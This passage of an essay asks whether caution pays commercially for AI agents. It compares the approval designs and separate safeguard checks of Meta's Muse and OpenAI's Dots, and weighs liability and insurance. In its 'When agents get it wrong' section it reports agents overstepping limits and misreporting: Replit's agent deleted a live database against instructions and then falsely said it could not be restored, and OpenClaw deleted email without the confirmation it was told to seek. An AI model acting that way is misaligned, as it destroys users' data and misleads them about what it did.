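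There is clearly demand for Muse, which reached the top of Apple's free app chart, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But setting up a free account is easy, and the figure doesn't show how many people still used Muse a month later or let it do anything important.

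Both products combine autonomy with confirmations:

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Part of ChatGPT plans from $20 a month | Free, with plans at $20 and $100 a month |
| Before a purchase | The user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves with a check such as a fingerprint | The user approves |
| Other actions | The user sets what the agent may do alone | The user approves sensitive actions such as sending an email |
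| Automatic safeguard | A separate check before the agent acts | A separate agent, Sentinel, allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user |
| Record | A record of each purchase | A full list of what the agent has done and plans to do |

The details about Muse come mainly from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Those about Dots come mainly from OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) and Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Most of these details are company promises, and independent tests might reveal gaps.

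The companies seem to disagree with Russell's critics, who say caution puts customers off. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes Meta as betting that people will adopt agents more readily if they can trust them. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* calls security the "bigger pitch". But trust here mostly means privacy and secure passwords, and Muse could keep a user's credit card safe and still buy the wrong item with it.

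The confirmations also don't depend much on how sure the agent is. An agent that asked only when unsure would reorder the same coffee without asking but check before buying an unfamiliar brand. The rules for Dots require approval for both purchases. Muse is somewhat more flexible. To avoid approval fatigue, it can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This approach still sorts actions by risk and permission, which is little evidence of whether the agent works out which of several things the user might want.

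OpenAI also treats the confirmations as temporary. Steele reports that the company expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, type of purchase or time. For now, *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) confirms that purchases still need the user's approval, even as the payment feature reaches more subscribers. If OpenAI's plan works, the selling point will be how rarely a dot has to ask for approval.

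OpenAI and Meta also seem to compete on price. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited cheaper computing when it extended Dots from its $100 plan to its $20 plan in December. The company says one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. A saving that large affects who can offer an agent, and at what price, much more than slightly better judgement about when to ask.

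Asking customers for approval hasn't persuaded other businesses to accept agents either. Muse asks its owner before it buys anything, but the owner's approval doesn't mean Amazon will accept the agent, and Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site. United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November.

### When agents get it wrong

The most often cited incident happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. According to Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, the agent had ignored 11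 warnings in capital letters.

Replit changed its product quickly. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The business didn't visibly suffer. In September, Replit announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion and that its annualized revenue had reached $150 million, up from under $3 million about a year earlier. It might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but customers didn't abandon it or the industry.

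In 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher who works on alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. Axios reports that it deleted files from her Mac, but Yue wrote on X that it deleted her email, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She said her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost that instruction. Her story spread widely, and months later Meta launched its own agent with an approval system that runs separately from the agent, though nothing suggests that her experience was the reason.

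These stories support Russell's argument less than they seem to, because in both the user had said exactly what they wanted. An assistant that reasoned carefully about its user's preferences would have behaved better, but so would one that needed a password to delete anything. Replit's remedy was to limit what the assistant could do. Access restrictions are cheaper to build than a model of what each customer values, and easier to explain to a customer who has lost a database.

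Some mistakes come from a wrong assumption about what people would accept. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let anyone make AI pictures of a person from that person's public Instagram photos. Meta had switched the feature on by default and did not notify the people whose photos were used. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) reports that Meta removed it after three days. Meta's staff made this decision, not an agent, but as in the cat example, asking people first would have prevented the mistake. Two months later the Muse agent, which has the same brand name, was at the top of the app chart.

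In his slides, Russell asks whether all errors in labelling photos are equally bad. He was probably thinking of 2015, when Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped using the label. Google Photos went on to pass a billion users in 2019.

In these cases, companies changed their products within days of an embarrassing failure, and there is no sign that the failures drove customers away. The sample is small and skewed towards companies that were growing fast. Companies that failed after a bad mistake would be harder to find, and nobody can count the people who decided against using any agent after reading about Lemkin's database.

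### Buyers, courts and insurers

A company that buys an assistant for its staff or customers can test it more thoroughly than a private user can, by running a trial with thousands of tasks and comparing error rates. It can also write requirements into the contract. Sellers act as though these buyers want control. For example, OpenAI sells a product called Presence for jobs such as resolving billing problems, and tells businesses that they decide what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over.

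That is an advertisement, and it shows what OpenAI thinks will sell. There seems to be no public independent evidence that buyers chose a supplier, or paid more, because its agent judged better when to ask. OpenAI's default settings are also some evidence against a commercial advantage from caution. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Dots became available to eligible business customers on 18 November unless an administrator opted out.

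Legal liability could do more than reputation to make caution profitable. In the subscription example, the company loses 0.6 subscribers because of the assistant's questions, or $12 a month at $20 each. If it had to pay $50 in compensation for every error, preventing five errors would save it $250. Customers would still have to notice an error and blame the assistant before they claimed, but caution would be profitable even if a far smaller share of them did so.

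Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misstated a policy rather than misjudged what a customer wanted, but the same reasoning could apply to an agent that a company offers to the public. The sum was too small to change an airline's behaviour unless many passengers made similar claims.

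The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence. They can't claim for a wasted afternoon or an unwanted ticket alone, so the typical error of an assistant that misread its user would fall outside the directive. A loss like Lemkin's would too, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

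Confirmations may also protect the seller more than the customer. Someone who approved a purchase with a fingerprint will find it hard to argue that the agent bought it without permission. OpenAI's plans for delegated purchases include "clear records of authorization", which would help settle a dispute in either side's favor. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to ask for approval even if its customers approve everything without looking and gain nothing from being asked.

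Insurance could, in theory, make prevented errors visible. If each error costs $200 to put right, an assistant that makes ten per 1,000 tasks should cost $2 per task to insure, and one that makes five should cost $1. The customer would see the difference on a bill without waiting eight years. Insurers need reliable data on errors to set these prices, and some have been moving away from the market. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from business policies.

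Muse users have limited protection if they pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Meta says they get cover for lost or damaged items and free returns on eligible purchases. This reduces what a wrong purchase costs the user. It also makes the purchase easier to undo, so by the reasoning in the ticket example, the agent should ask less often. Protection of this kind can therefore replace caution. It can also reward caution if Meta pays for the returns, because Meta then has a reason to prevent errors. If Stripe or the shop pays, Meta can let its agent guess more often without paying for the returns that result.

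### What a real test would need

The closest evidence comes from the user studies in earlier sections. People were somewhat more satisfied with assistants that asked good questions, and in the *CollabLLM* study they also finished their tasks sooner. But satisfaction after an hour in an experiment is a poor predictor of what people will pay for, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

A convincing test would randomly assign customers to one of two versions of the same assistant, with the same underlying model, price and safeguards. One version would decide when to ask questions based on its estimate of what the customer wants, and the other would follow fixed rules. Both would ask about the same number of questions in total. The company would then compare cancellations, spending, refunds and complaints over several months. A third group, whose assistant asked only legally required questions, would show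 whether customers value caution at all.

Large AI companies could easily run this test, and some may have done so. They have little reason to publish the result, because a company that found an advantage would prefer to keep it, and one that found that customers left when the assistant asked more questions would be unlikely to publicize that.

### One company or the whole industry?

Russell's example is awkward as business advice. If one company's robot cooks a cat and the whole industry collapses, the careful companies fail along with the careless one, so their caution gives them no commercial advantage.

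Suppose ten companies sell household robots, and the market is worth $100 million to each. Each has a 1% chance per year of a disaster that would end the market for everyone. One of them could halve its own risk for $2 million. This would reduce the chance of losing its $100 million by about half a percentage point, which is worth about $0.5 million, so it wouldn't spend the money. The other nine would gain about $4.5 million between them. The precaution is worth about $5 million to the ten companies together, more than twice its cost, but no single company has a reason to take it.

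Caution gives a company a commercial advantage if buyers can tell companies apart. A disaster then ruins only the company responsible, and its customers move to rivals with a better record, so a careful company keeps its own customers and gains some from others. The more the public blames "robots" in general, the more a disaster also hurts careful companies, and the weaker their advantage.

In the same essay, Russell writes that the benefits of nuclear power have largely failed to materialise because of insufficient attention to containment at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Operators with good records also lost public support and faced stricter rules after those accidents. If accidents with AI agents have similar effects, the economic argument gives little reason to expect companies to be cautious without common standards. It does give companies a reason to accept such standards, or governments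 a reason to impose them, because a standard makes a careless company bear costs that it would otherwise pass on to the rest.

The industry's interests can also differ from the public's. Agents that make many small mistakes might never cause a scandal, and companies could do very well even if each customer lost a few hours a year. Some of the people agents affect aren't the industry's customers. For example, an assistant could book tables at four restaurants to keep its user's options open and then cancel three, which would suit the user and the company but leave three restaurants with empty tables. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has already told users it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.
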